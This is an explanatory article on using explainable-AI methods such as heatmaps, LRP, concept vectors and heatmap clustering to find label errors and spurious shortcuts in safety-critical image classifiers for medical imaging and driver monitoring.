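# Using explainable AI to find and correct data and model errors in safety-critical image classifiers

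## What goes wrong in the data behind a safety-critical image classifier?

An image classifier is a program that assigns an image to one of a fixed list of classes, such as "collapsed lung" or "no collapsed lung" for a chest X-ray, or "eyes open" or "eyes closed" for a frame from a camera in a car. It is safety-critical when its mistakes can contribute to someone's injury or death. Nearly all current image classifiers are deep neural networks, in which an algorithm fits the decision rule to example images instead of a programmer writing it. The resulting rule consists of millions of numbers, called weights, that an engineer cannot read like ordinary code. Explainable AI refers to methods that estimate what such a network's predictions depended on. Developers use these methods for debugging, often to look for faults introduced by the example images.

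### Training, validation and testing

Developers start with a collection of images, each labelled with its class, and split it into three parts, usually at random. The European Commission's *Article 3* page, which reproduces the definitions in the EU's AI Act, distinguishes the parts by purpose. Developers use training data to fit the model's learnable parameters. An algorithm repeatedly runs each image through the network, compares the output with the label, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. Developers use validation data to make the choices that fitting leaves open, such as the size of the network or when to stop training. They set testing data aside until the end, then use it to get an independent estimate of how the finished system performs. Medical regulators use "validation" differently. In *Technical Framework for Artificial Intelligence Life Cycle Management* (2026),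 a draft from the International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), it means confirming with objective evidence that a device meets the requirements of its intended use.

A random split produces test images that are new to the model but otherwise like the training images. Testing on them can catch overfitting, where a model has in effect memorised its training images and fails on any others. It can't catch a flaw that runs through the whole collection, because the training, validation and test sets all contain that flaw.

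Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, give a toy example of this in which they trained a small network to tell stars from moons. In the training images, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. At least three rules could separate the two classes: shape, position, or the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. All three rules score well on a test set with the same arrangement, so good accuracy there doesn't reveal which one the network learned. When Geirhos and colleagues broke the link between position and class, the network's accuracy fell to chance because it had learned position.

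Validation sets have the same weakness, as Delzer and Bender (2026) point out in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations*. A developer who chooses the candidate model with the highest validation score may therefore choose the one that relies most on the flaw.

### Four kinds of data fault

The simplest fault is a wrong label. If an annotator misses a collapsed lung and labels the X-ray "healthy", training pushes the network towards the same mistake. Such errors are common even in widely used datasets. *Towards Effective Tools for Debugging Machine Learning Models* (Adebayo, 2022) cites an analysis of MS COCO, a collection of everyday photographs, that found errors in up to 37% of the annotations, about 273,834 in all. If the same annotators labelled the test images, a model can score higher by repeating their errors.

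Missing or rare conditions are harder to notice because there are few or no images of them to inspect. *Supporting DNN Safety Analysis and Retraining through Heatmap-based Unsupervised Learning* (Fahmy, Pastore and colleagues, 2020) describes a system that IEE, a maker of in-car sensors, was developing to judge where a driver is looking. The simulator that supplied its eye images produced very few with the head turned fully to one side, where one eye is barely visible. If one test image in fifty showed such a head, and the classifier got all of these wrong but 99% of the others right, its overall accuracy would still be 97%.

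Class definitions can be incomplete, leaving some images with no correct label. IEE's gaze classifier had eight classes for gaze directions, ranging from top left to bottom right, but none for a gaze at the middle or for closed eyes. Fahmy, Pastore and Briand (2022), in *HUDD*, found both omissions among the causes of its errors. With these classes, the classifier has to assign a driver with closed eyes to one of the eight gaze directions. More training images cannot correct this unless someone also adds the missing class.

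A spurious feature is something in an image that correlates with the label in the training data but is not valid evidence for it. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) lists surgical markings in dermatology photographs, chest drains and left/right markers in X-rays, and the make of an MRI scanner. Some of these signals are invisible to humans.

Whether a feature is spurious depends on the task. Steinmann and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders*, use the example of sorting birds into waterbirds and landbirds. The water behind a bird is spurious if the task is to classify by the bird's body, but relevant if the task is to classify by habitat. They also separate correlations that exist in the world from those introduced by how people collected the images. Waterbirds do appear on water more often,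 whereas a photographer's signature found only on the waterbird pictures comes from the collection. Pictures from more photographers would dilute the signature, but ordinary bird pictures would still show most waterbirds on water.

### Shortcuts and Clever Hans

A shortcut is a learned decision rule that relies on a spurious feature. Geirhos and colleagues define shortcuts as rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail under harder conditions, such as real use. One of their examples is a pneumonia detector that had learned to recognise which hospital a scan came from, for instance by a metal token on the scan.

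Researchers also call this the Clever Hans effect, after a horse in early twentieth-century Germany that appeared to do arithmetic by tapping its hoof. In 1907 the psychologist Oskar Pfungst showed that Hans was reacting to small involuntary movements of the person asking. The horse got 50 of 56 answers right when it could see the questioner, but only 2 of 35 when it could not. Pfungst had to remove the cue to show this, because more exhibitions with the cue present would not have settled the matter.

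In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) examined an image classifier trained on PASCAL VOC 2007, a benchmark of 9,963 photographs. The model recognised horses with excellent accuracy, but it was relying on a previously unnoticed source tag near the edge of about a fifth of the horse pictures. When the researchers removed the tag, the model could no longer classify the picture as a horse, and when they pasted the tag onto a picture of a Ferrari, the model's answer changed from "car" to "horse". A neural network trained for the same task relied on the horse and rider, but it also scored very well, so the difference could not be seen from the test scores.

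Steinmann and colleagues give several reasons why a model learns the shortcut even when the proper feature is also in the image. The training objective measures only whether the label is right, not how the model reached it. Training also tends to favor whatever is easiest to learn, and a crisp printed tag is easier than a faint line at the edge of a lung. Sometimes the proper feature is noisier than the shortcut, so the shortcut predicts the label better on the available data. Adebayo cites evidence that networks can pick up a spurious association from as few as three training examples.

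Kina and Petersen (2026) say in *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation* that newer foundation models, which are large networks pretrained on broad image collections, do not solve the shortcut problem. If the network can identify a non-disease feature that correlates with the label, nothing prevents a classifier built on top from using it.

### A worked example

An image classifier's test score can differ greatly from its real performance. In an invented example, a hospital collects 1,000 chest X-rays, 500 from patients with a disease and 500 from healthy people. One of its scanners, used mostly for the sickest patients, prints a small tag in the corner of the image. The tag is on 450 of the diseased images (90%) and 50 of the healthy ones (10%). A model trained on these images learns only the rule "tag means disease".

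The developers test it on 200 further images from the same hospital, half of them diseased. The rule is right about the 90 diseased images that have the tag and the 90 healthy images that lack it, so it scores 180 out of 200, or 90%. More generally, let p be the share of diseased images with the tag and q the share of healthy images with the tag. On a test with equal numbers of each,

accuracy = ½p + ½(1 − q).

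With p = 0.9 and q = 0.1, this gives an accuracy of 0.9. If the tag is unrelated to disease, p equals q, so the two cancel and the accuracy is 0.5, no better than chance, however common the tag is.

| Where the 200 images come from | Diseased images with tag | Healthy images with tag | Accuracy | Missed patients | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same hospital | 90 of 100 | 10 of 100 | 90% | 10 | 10 |
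| Hospital that tags half of all images | 50 of 100 | 50 of 100 | 50% | 50 | 50 |
| Hospital that never prints the tag | 0 of 100 | 0 of 100 | 50% | 100 | 0 |
| Hospital that tags everything | 100 of 100 | 100 of 100 | 50% | 0 | 100 |

The last three rows have the same accuracy but very different consequences. At the hospital without tags, the model calls everyone healthy, so it misses every sick patient. Suppose the developers had another model that relied on the lungs and was right 85% of the time everywhere. It would have scored lower than the tag rule on the internal test, and they would probably have dropped it.

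All 20 errors in the internal test fell on diseased images without a tag and healthy images with one, where the rule scored 0%. But the developers could see this only if somebody had recorded which images had the tag, as well as which showed disease. Researchers call these extra labels group labels, and they call the lowest accuracy for any combination of class and spurious feature the worst-group accuracy.

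Real models usually combine the shortcut with some proper evidence, but their performance can still fall below chance when the shortcut no longer holds. Kina and Petersen trained a network on chest X-rays in which a chest drain was present in 75% of the cases of pneumothorax (a collapsed lung) and correspondingly rare in the other images. They measured AUROC, the probability that the model ranks a random diseased image above a random healthy one, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. The AUROC was 0.995 on test images where drain and disease went together. It was 0.226 on images where the pneumothorax patients had no drain and the others did, which means the model ranked more than three-quarters of the pairs the wrong way round.

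### From a wrong answer to a hazard

A hazard is a condition of the whole system that can lead to harm, so a wrong classification is not a hazard by itself. Whether it creates one depends on what surrounds the model. The AI Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity, and accuracy doesn't measure either.

A car with the driver-monitoring camera might sound a warning when the driver looks away from the road for two seconds. The software can average away errors in isolated frames, but if the classifier misreads every frame in which the driver's head is fully turned, the warning fails in the situation it was meant for. Both faults could produce the same number of wrong frames in a test, and neither would matter in a parked car.

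Engineers therefore consider more than the size of a group of errors. *Supporting Safety Analysis of Image-processing DNNs through Clustering-based Approaches* (2023) treats each root cause of error, such as an object lying in a child seat, as a usage scenario for which engineers judge how likely it is, how badly it could affect safety, and what countermeasure is possible. For errors caused by a turned head, one countermeasure is a second camera at a different angle. This removes much of the hazard, although the classifier's error remains.

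If a diagnostic aid misses a pneumothorax and a radiologist catches it independently, no harm follows. The danger arises when the radiologist relies on the model's reading. The IMDRF draft calls this automation bias, a tendency to rely on automated systems over one's own knowledge or skills, and warns that it may develop over time and escape testing. The drain shortcut is especially bad here because the model misses patients who don't have a drain. Patients with a drain have already been diagnosed and treated, so the patients it misses are the ones for whom an alert could have made a difference.

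### The development cycle

Developers who use explanations add a loop to ordinary training and testing. They inspect the model's predictions, find a pattern that looks like a fault, label the images it affects, repair the model, and test again.

For the inspection they can draw on several families of explanation.

- A heatmap gives each pixel or internal unit a score for its contribution to one prediction.
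- A concept vector is a direction in the model's internal activations that stands for a recognisable thing, such as a ruler or a pacemaker.
- A counterfactual image is an image changed as little as possible so that the model's prediction flips.
- Training-data attribution estimates which training images were responsible for a given prediction.

Most explainable AI methods explain one prediction at a time, but a fault only shows up as a pattern across many predictions. Developers therefore group images with similar explanations, or sort misclassified images into root-cause clusters, in which the classifier appears to fail for the same reason. Someone who knows the field then has to decide whether what the images in a group have in common is a fault.

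Researchers have begun to automate part of that judgement. In an experiment in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026), all 576 training X-rays with pneumothorax showed a drain and none of the 576 others did. The researchers split a medical image model's internal activations into 12,288 features, kept the 120 that best separated the two classes, and had a language model score each one for spuriousness without access to drain labels. They then used the features rated most spurious to label the images automatically.

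Developers can correct wrong labels, collect images of a missing condition or add a missing class. If the model relies on a spurious feature, they can rebalance the training images or change the model itself. Labelling by hand is often the most laborious step, since it may mean going back over thousands of images to correct their classes or record which contain a tag. The repaired model also needs to be tested on images from another source, because the tag rule scored 90% on the original test set. In *Good machine learning practice for medical device development* (2025), IMDRF asks manufacturers to address every source of dependence between training and test sets, including shared patients, sites and methods of data acquisition, and to do external validation in proportion to the risk.

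## How is it calculated which parts of an image drove a prediction?

To classify an image, a network computes a score for each class and picks the class with the highest one. Most explanation methods calculate how much each pixel contributed to that score, usually using its value before a final step called softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Coloring each pixel by its contribution gives a heatmap. For the X-ray model that had learned "tag means disease", a good heatmap would highlight the corner with the tag.

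The methods define "had to do with it" differently, so they can produce quite different heatmaps for the same prediction.

### Gradients

The simplest measure is the gradient, which is how much the class score would change if a pixel became very slightly brighter. If S(x) is the score of the chosen class for image x, the heatmap is

M(x) = ∂S(x)/∂x,

with one number per pixel, or three in a color image. Software computes all of them in a single backward pass through the network, much as it does during training.

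Raw gradients look noisy. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, showed one likely reason. They altered a photograph by less than a person could see, and the gradient at a single pixel swung sharply even though the classification stayed correct throughout. Their remedy is to add random noise to n copies of the image and average the n heatmaps:

SmoothGrad(x) = (1/n) Σ M(x + noise).

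They preferred noise of 10–20% of the pixel range and saw little improvement beyond 50 copies. They chose these values by eye because there was no true heatmap to compare with. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) uses similar settings, with noise of 5–20% and about 50 copies.

The way a developer displays the gradients also affects what the map shows. The gradients for a ball are negative if it is dark on a bright background and positive if it is white on a dark one, so Smilkov and colleagues got clearer maps from photographs by ignoring the sign of the gradient. The sign was informative for handwritten digits, which are always white in their dataset. A few extreme pixels can also leave the rest of the map almost black unless the developer caps their values. Some methods multiply the gradient by the pixel value, which makes the map look sharper, but a black ball can never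 show up if black is stored as 0.

### Integrated gradients

A gradient can be zero for the very feature that decided the prediction. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give an example with one input:

f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x),

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with 0. The output rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and then stays flat. At x = 2 the gradient is 0, although the output would also be 0 if x were 0. A crisp hospital tag could have the same effect: once the model is certain, making the tag slightly brighter changes nothing.

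Integrated gradients avoid this by starting from a baseline image x′, often all black, and fading gradually to the real image. The method adds up the gradients along the way:

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂S(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα.

In the example, with a baseline of 0, the gradient is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second. The integral is therefore ½, and multiplying it by the distance of 2 gives 1, which is how much the output changed. In general, the scores of all pixels add up to the difference between the class score of the image and that of the baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues call this property completeness. In practice, computing the integral takes 20 to 300 gradient calculations.

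The user chooses the baseline, and this choice can hide relevant pixels. A pixel that has the same value in the input image and the baseline always gets zero relevance, because the factor (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) is zero. With a black baseline, the black markings of a ruler in a skin photograph would therefore get zero relevance, even if the model relied on them.

### Shapley values

Another approach is to cover part of the image and see how far the score falls. This can mislead when two parts carry the same evidence, because covering either one alone may change nothing. Shapley values, which come from game theory, deal with this by measuring what a part adds to every possible combination of the others, and averaging:

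φᵢ = Σ_S [ |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ].

Here M is the number of parts, S is a combination that doesn't include part i, and v(S) is the model's expected output when only the parts in S are visible. The first bracket is the weight of each combination.

The sum has too many terms to compute over individual pixels, so users first divide the image into patches of similar pixels, called superpixels. Even 20 superpixels have over a million combinations. Kernel SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee (2017) introduced in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, tries only a sample of combinations and estimates the Shapley values by weighted linear regression. It needs no gradients or access to the network's internals, but it has to run the model many times.

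A network can't process an image with missing pixels, so users have to fill the hidden parts, for example with an average of the neighboring pixels or with the same region from other images. This choice can determine whether a shortcut is visible in the explanation. In the invented hospital, half of all images had the tag, including 90% of the diseased ones. Suppose the model outputs 1 for an image with the tag and 0 otherwise, and a developer wants to explain its output for a diseased patient's tagged image. The image has two parts, the tag corner and the lungs.

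With both parts hidden, the expected output is 0.5, and with the tag visible it is 1. When only the lungs are visible, the developer can fill the corner from a random image. The expected output is still 0.5, so the tag gets a Shapley value of 0.5 and the lungs get 0. The developer can instead fill the corner only from images with similar, diseased lungs. Of those images, 90% have a tag, so the expected output is 0.9. The tag now gets ½(0.5 + 0.1) = 0.3 and the lungs get ½(0.4 + 0) = 0.2, which is 40% of the credit even though the model doesn't use them.

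Lundberg and Lee define their values by filling in the removed parts of an image to fit the parts that remain, but they usually approximate this by assuming that the parts are independent and filling them in at random. Random filling is better for finding shortcuts, but it creates images unlike anything in the training data, and the model's output for these may mean little.

Integrated gradients and Shapley values can disagree even when they use the same baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of a function that returns the smaller of two inputs, with a baseline of 0 for both and actual values of 1 and 3. Integrated gradients give all the credit to the first input because it is the smaller one and so determines the output. Shapley values split the credit equally because raising either input alone leaves the output at 0. Sundararajan and colleagues call the preference for one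 answer "somewhat subjective".

### Grad-CAM

Grad-CAM gives a coarser map of regions. It is designed for convolutional networks, which slide small filters across the image. Each filter detects a pattern and produces a feature map, a grid showing where that pattern occurred. Early filters respond to edges and colors, and later ones to things like eyes or wheels.

Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, usually take the last convolutional layer. They first compute how strongly each feature map Aᵏ affects the class score, by averaging the gradient over all Z cells of the grid:

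αₖ = (1/Z) Σᵢⱼ ∂S/∂Aᵏᵢⱼ.

Then they add up the feature maps with these weights and set negative totals to zero:

heatmap = ReLU(Σₖ αₖAᵏ).

For a picture of a cat and a dog, the Grad-CAM map for each class covered that animal. Some of the finer pixel methods gave nearly identical maps for both classes.

The map has the same resolution as the layer's grid, which was 14 by 14 in the networks used. On an image 224 pixels wide, each cell covers a square of 16 by 16 pixels, so the map may not separate a small printed tag from what is next to it. Earlier layers have finer grids, but their maps separate the classes less well. Setting negative totals to zero also removes any evidence against the class from the map.

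### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts with the class score and divides it among the units of the layer before, then divides their shares again, and so on back to the pixels. Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, require the total to stay the same from one layer to the next. In their basic rule, a unit k with relevance Rₖ passes relevance back to each of its inputs in proportion to what that input contributed:

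Rᵢ←ₖ = Rₖ × aᵢwᵢₖ / Σₕ aₕwₕₖ,

where aᵢ is the activation (output value) of input i and wᵢₖ is the weight of its connection to k. If an input feeds several units, it adds up the relevance from all of them.

Take an output unit with a relevance of 2.5 and two inputs, A and B:

| Input | Activation | Weight | Contribution | Share | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 20% | 0.5 |
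| B | 2 | 1 | 2 | 80% | 2 |
| Total | | | 2.5 | 100% | 2.5 |

Suppose A and B are themselves internal units fed by two pixels with values 1 and 3. A receives only the first pixel, with weight 1, and B receives both, each with weight 0.5. A's relevance of 0.5 goes entirely to the first pixel. B received 0.5 from the first pixel and 1.5 from the second, so its relevance of 2 splits into 0.5 and 1.5. The pixels end up with relevances of 1 and 1.5, which again add up to 2.5.

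The calculation has produced scores for A and B as well as for the pixels. In a real network, it produces a heatmap for every internal layer in the same way. Fahmy and colleagues chose LRP for their driver-monitoring work partly for these internal heatmaps, because internal layers respond less to irrelevant details such as the background. They also rejected Grad-CAM, mistakenly claiming that it does not work with convolutional layers, which are the layers Selvaraju and colleagues built it for.

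Negative weights make things more complicated. Suppose the output unit has a third input, C, with an activation of 1 and a weight of −0.5. The output falls to 2, and there are several ways to divide it:

| Rule | A | B | C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic rule | 0.5 | 2 | −0.5 | 2 |
| Gamma rule, γ = 1 | 0.44 | 1.78 | −0.22 | 2 |
| Positive weights only | 0.4 | 1.6 | 0 | 2 |

The gamma rule multiplies every positive weight by 1 + γ before dividing the relevance, so positive evidence counts for more. The epsilon rule adds a small number to the denominator, which keeps the shares from becoming enormous when positive and negative contributions nearly cancel but loses a little relevance at each step.

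Bach and colleagues defined LRP by constraints that many rules can satisfy, so users still have to choose a rule. *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks* (2017) recommends starting with rules that give only positive relevance, and trying others if the heatmaps are too diffuse. *Relative Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (2025) says the main problem with the rules is that they have to be tuned or mixed for each dataset.

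Sundararajan and colleagues raise the more basic objection that LRP may assign different heatmaps to two networks that are wired differently but give the same output for every possible image. Gradients avoid this problem because they depend only on the function the network computes. The objection matters less to someone who wants to know what happens inside one particular network, as Fahmy and colleagues did.

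### Vision transformers

Vision transformers cut the image into patches, often 16 by 16 pixels, and represent each patch as a list of numbers. In the attention layers, each patch takes in a weighted mixture of information from the others. These attention weights can be displayed as a heatmap, and a method called attention rollout combines them across all layers. The result is the same for every class, so it can't separate evidence for "collapsed lung" from evidence for "no collapsed lung".

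Gradient methods and Shapley values work on transformers without changes. Grad-CAM needs a substitute for the feature maps, such as the last layer's attention weights. LRP needs new rules, which Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues (2024) derived in *AttnLRP*. For example, where the network multiplies an attention weight by a patch's value, each gets half the relevance. Normalization layers, which rescale their inputs, pass relevance through unchanged, because a standard linear approximation could lose 99% of it there.

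Achtibat and colleagues compared these methods on a vision transformer trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs. They blanked out the image bit by bit, once from the most relevant parts to the least and once in reverse, and measured the gap between the two class-score curves. A larger gap is better, and a random ordering scored 0.01.

| Method | Gap |
|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | −0.04 |
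| Grad-CAM (adapted) | 0.27 |
| Attention rollout | 1.31 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.54 |
| Older transformer LRP, epsilon rule | 2.53 |
| Kernel SHAP | 4.71 |
| Older transformer LRP, gamma rule | 6.06 |
| AttnLRP, gamma rule | 6.19 |

SmoothGrad did no better than chance here, so a developer who moves from a convolutional network to a transformer can't assume that a familiar method still works. Most of LRP's advantage came from the gamma rule, and the new attention rules added only 0.13. Achtibat and colleagues acknowledge that tuning gamma remains crucial for vision transformers. *Revisiting LRP* points out that earlier versions of LRP for transformers leave out the positional encoding, the numbers that record where each patch was in the image, so they don't preserve the total relevance.

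### Concept vectors

A heatmap shows where the relevant pixels are, but not what they depict. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, let the developer ask about a named concept across a whole class. The method, called TCAV, has four steps:

1. The developer collects images that contain the concept, such as hospital tags, and random images for comparison. Kim and colleagues used as few as 30 concept images in some experiments.
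2. The network processes both sets, and the developer records the activations at one internal layer.
3. A linear classifier learns to separate the two sets of activations. Its weights form the concept vector v, which points from "no tag" towards "tag".
4. For each image of the class, software computes how the class score would change if the activations moved slightly in that direction.

The last step is to calculate ∇S · v for each image, where ∇S is the gradient of the class score with respect to the layer's activations. The TCAV score is the fraction of images for which the result is positive. If moving towards "tag" raises the disease score in 450 of 500 diseased images, the TCAV score is 0.9. The size of the effect doesn't count, so a concept that raises the class score only slightly, but does so in every image, gets a TCAV score of 1.

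Even a random set of images gives a vector, so Kim and colleagues repeat the procedure, typically 500 times with different random images, and accept the concept only if the scores differ significantly from 0.5.

*Navigating Neural Space* (Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues, 2022) identifies a flaw in step 3. A classifier's weights separate the two sets well, but they may not point in the direction in which the concept changes the activations. For example, in a layer with two units, a tag might raise unit 1 by 1 and leave unit 2 unchanged, while the image's brightness raises or lowers both equally. The best classifier subtracts unit 2 from unit 1 to cancel the brightness, so its weights are (1, −1), but the tag's effect is (1, 0). If the class score is unit 1 plus twice unit 2, adding a tag raises it by 1, whereas moving along (1, −1) changes it by 1 − 2 = −1. With TCAV, it would wrongly appear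 that tags always lower the score.

The proposed alternative is a pattern-based vector. For a concept that is either present or absent, this vector is the average activation of the images with the concept minus the average of those without it. In the example, brightness averages out and the result is (1, 0). If the tagged images were also brighter on average, the vector would include brightness too, so the developer still needs comparable images in both groups.

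To test this, they generated cartoon birds in ten classes, each defined by a single part such as the beak or wings, and randomized all the other parts. A network could classify the birds only by the defining part, so its TCAV score should have been far from 0.5. Pattern-based vectors gave scores as far from 0.5 as possible in all three networks, while vectors from classifiers did so in only one. But classifiers were better at detecting whether an image contained the concept, so they may still be the better choice for that.

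A concept vector can also produce a heatmap. In *Ensuring Medical AI Safety*, Pahde, Wiegand and colleagues (2025) multiply each activation by the matching entry of the vector, then use LRP to trace the result back to the pixels. The heatmaps outlined rulers and plasters in skin photographs and pacemakers in chest X-rays. Because concept vectors need only the activations of a layer, they used them with both vision transformers and convolutional networks.

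### Sparse autoencoders

Concept vectors require someone to think of the concept first. Another approach is to look at which images most activate each of the network's units, but many units respond to several unrelated things, and several units may respond to the same thing. One likely reason is that a network represents more concepts than it has units, so it has to spread each concept over a combination of them.

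A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that tries to separate these mixtures. It converts a layer's activations a into a much longer list of features f, most of which are zero for any given image, and then reconstructs the activations from that list:

f = ReLU(Wa + b), â = Df + c.

Training adjusts W, b, D and c to minimize

‖a − â‖² + λ Σ fᵢ.

The first term penalizes reconstruction errors, and the second penalizes using many features at once. If this works well, each feature stands for a single thing, such as a ruler, and the matching column of D can serve as its concept vector.

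No labels are needed, but someone has to look at the images that activate a feature to find out what it represents. Training doesn't guarantee that the hospital tag gets its own feature. The autoencoder may drop rare features if λ is high, or leave features mixed if λ is low.

### Counterfactual images

The usual way to generate a counterfactual image is to search for an image x′ that minimizes

loss(model(x′), target class) + λ × distance(x, x′).

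The first term pushes the prediction towards the other class, and the second keeps the image close to the original.

If the search can alter pixels freely, it usually finds a faint pattern of noise that flips the prediction but that a person can't interpret. Developers therefore add a generative model, a network that has learned to produce realistic images. It encodes the X-ray as a list of numbers, and the search changes those numbers instead of the pixels. After each change, the generative model generates a new image from the numbers and the classifier scores it. The search stops when the prediction flips, and the developer compares the new image with the original. If the only visible difference is that the tag is gone, the classifier was probably relying on the tag.

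A heatmap may highlight the right region without showing which of its properties mattered, such as color, shape or texture. A counterfactual image can show this, and can also reveal that the model relied on something being absent. When the chest-drain model misses a collapsed lung because there is no drain, a heatmap has no drain to highlight, but the counterfactual search can add one to the image.

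The generative model can introduce errors of its own. If drains and collapsed lungs nearly always appear together in its training images, it may also change the lung whenever it adds a drain, so the developer can't tell which change flipped the prediction. Different distance measures can also produce different counterfactual images of the same X-ray.

### Comparing the methods

| Method | Question | What it needs | Choices that affect the result |
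|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient, SmoothGrad | Which pixels would change the score if they changed slightly? | Gradients | Noise level, number of copies, use of signs |
| Integrated gradients | How much did each pixel add compared with a baseline? | Gradients and a baseline image | Baseline, path from baseline to image |
| Shapley values | How much does each part add, averaged over combinations of the others? | Many runs of the model | Division into parts, what fills hidden parts, number of samples |
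| Grad-CAM | Which regions raised the class score? | Gradients and feature maps | Layer |
| LRP | How does the score divide among units and pixels? | Weights and activations of every layer | Rule for each layer, gamma, epsilon |
| Concept vectors, TCAV | How often does a concept push the class score up? | Images labeled for the concept, gradients | Example images, layer, type of vector |
| Sparse autoencoder | Which separate features are mixed together in the units? | Activations from many images | Number of features, λ, layer |
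| Counterfactual image | What change would flip the prediction? | Usually a generative model | Generative model, distance measure, λ |

Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, argue that every heatmap method depends on assumptions. They cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks, which found that the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5, where 1 means the same order of importance. They write that it usually makes little sense to ask which of two differing heatmaps is correct, because the methods measure different things. They recommend that anyone who publishes a heatmap also report the settings behind it, such as the baseline or what replaced the hidden parts.

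## How are spurious features found across thousands of images?

A developer looking for an unknown shortcut may have thousands of heatmaps to check. Checking them one at a time is slow, and the developer can easily miss a shortcut that affects only a small share of the images. If software groups similar heatmaps first, the developer can look at a few examples from each group.

### Clustering heatmaps

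The best-known method of this kind is Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy), which Lapuschkin and colleagues introduced in 2019. It usually works on one class at a time:

1. Compute an LRP heatmap for every image of the class.
2. Shrink the heatmaps to the same small size, which makes them quicker to compare.
3. Compare the heatmaps in pairs and cluster the similar ones.
4. Show the user the clusters that stand clearly apart from the rest.

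Step 3 uses spectral clustering, which treats the heatmaps as a network with links between similar ones. A calculation on the table of links gives a series of numbers called eigenvalues. If the network consists of four separate pieces, exactly four eigenvalues are zero. Real clusters overlap a little, so the user determines how many there are by looking for a sudden jump in the series, called an eigengap.

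SpRAy compares heatmaps instead of images because it is meant to show how the model behaves. The model can classify two similar-looking photographs for different reasons.

Lapuschkin and colleagues first noticed the source tag on the horse pictures by looking at individual heatmaps. They then ran SpRAy on the whole horse class, which separated four strategies the model used. In one cluster, the model relied on the horse and rider, and in another on hurdles and other things that go with riding. In the other two, one of portrait pictures and one of landscape pictures, it relied on the tag. This case became a standard example of what heatmaps can reveal, although researchers challenged it in 2026.

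The same study has a better test of SpRAy, because it involved a shortcut that nobody knew about. The neural network that had correctly relied on horses and riders had its own flaw in the "aeroplane" class. The network accepted only square images, so software had padded the borders of the others. Around aeroplanes this padding was mostly plain blue, and the network had learned to use it as evidence of an aeroplane. The researchers had looked at heatmaps for all 20 classes without noticing this, but the eigengaps for aeroplanes showed that the network was using very distinct strategies. When they padded the images differently, the network's output changed strongly.

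### Features that move around

SpRAy compares heatmaps position by position, so it works best when the spurious feature is always in the same place. Suppose a model classified two X-rays by a hospital tag, which is at the top left of one and the bottom right of the other. Shrunk to one value per quarter, the first heatmap is (1, 0, 0, 0) and the second is (0, 0, 0, 1). Their cosine similarity is 0 because the patterns don't overlap, while identical patterns would have a similarity of 1.

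A single unit inside the network may detect tags anywhere in the image. For each unit, the developer can take the highest relevance across all positions, a step called max-pooling. If the network has one unit for tags and one for lungs, both X-rays now give (1, 0). Their similarity is 1, so clustering this internal relevance puts them in the same group.

Pahde and colleagues compared the two versions on a network that recognizes melanoma, a skin cancer, in close-up photographs. When they clustered the ordinary heatmaps, they could pick out images with a black circle around the lesion, which comes from the microscope and is always in the same place, but images with a ruler were scattered across the plot. When they clustered the internal relevance instead, the ruler images formed their own group.

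Prototypical Concept-based eXplanations (PCX) also starts from max-pooled internal relevance, but fits a Gaussian mixture model to it, which represents the data as several overlapping bell-shaped clouds. The center of each cloud is a prototype, a typical way the model recognizes the class. For each prototype, the user sees typical images and the units with the highest relevance. PCX helps users find both common and unusual strategies because it shows a prototype for every cloud.

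### Searching for odd units

The internal relevance scores form a table with a row for each image and a column for each unit. SpRAy and PCX compare the rows to find groups of images. A developer can also compare the columns to find units that the model uses in an unusual way. Two units are similar if their relevance rises and falls on the same images. Software plots similar units near each other in two dimensions, and the developer looks at the units far from the rest and the images in which each had the highest relevance.

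DORA (Data-agnostic Representation Analysis) looks for spurious features without a dataset. For each unit, it generates an artificial image that activates the unit as strongly as possible, then records how strongly the other units respond to that image. Units with similar responses appear close together in a plot.

Comparing columns can be quicker because a network often has far fewer units than the dataset has images. But it relies on the network having several similar units for most features, and it works less well for units that respond to several unrelated features.

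Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues, in *Spurious Features Everywhere*, avoided relying on single units by searching for directions in the activations. A class score is a weighted sum of the activations φ(x) in the layer before it, plus a constant. They multiplied each activation by its weight for the class, w, to get a list of contributions,

ψ(x) = w ⊙ φ(x),

where ⊙ means multiplying entry by entry. They then applied principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions v₁, v₂ and so on in which these lists vary most among the training images of the class. This splits the class score into one part for each direction:

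S(x) = constant + Σₗ αₗ(x), where αₗ(x) = (Σⱼ vₗⱼ) × [vₗ · (ψ(x) − ψ̄)].

Here ψ̄ is the average of ψ over the class. If direction 2 represents a bird feeder, α₂ measures how much the feeder added to the score for "hummingbird".

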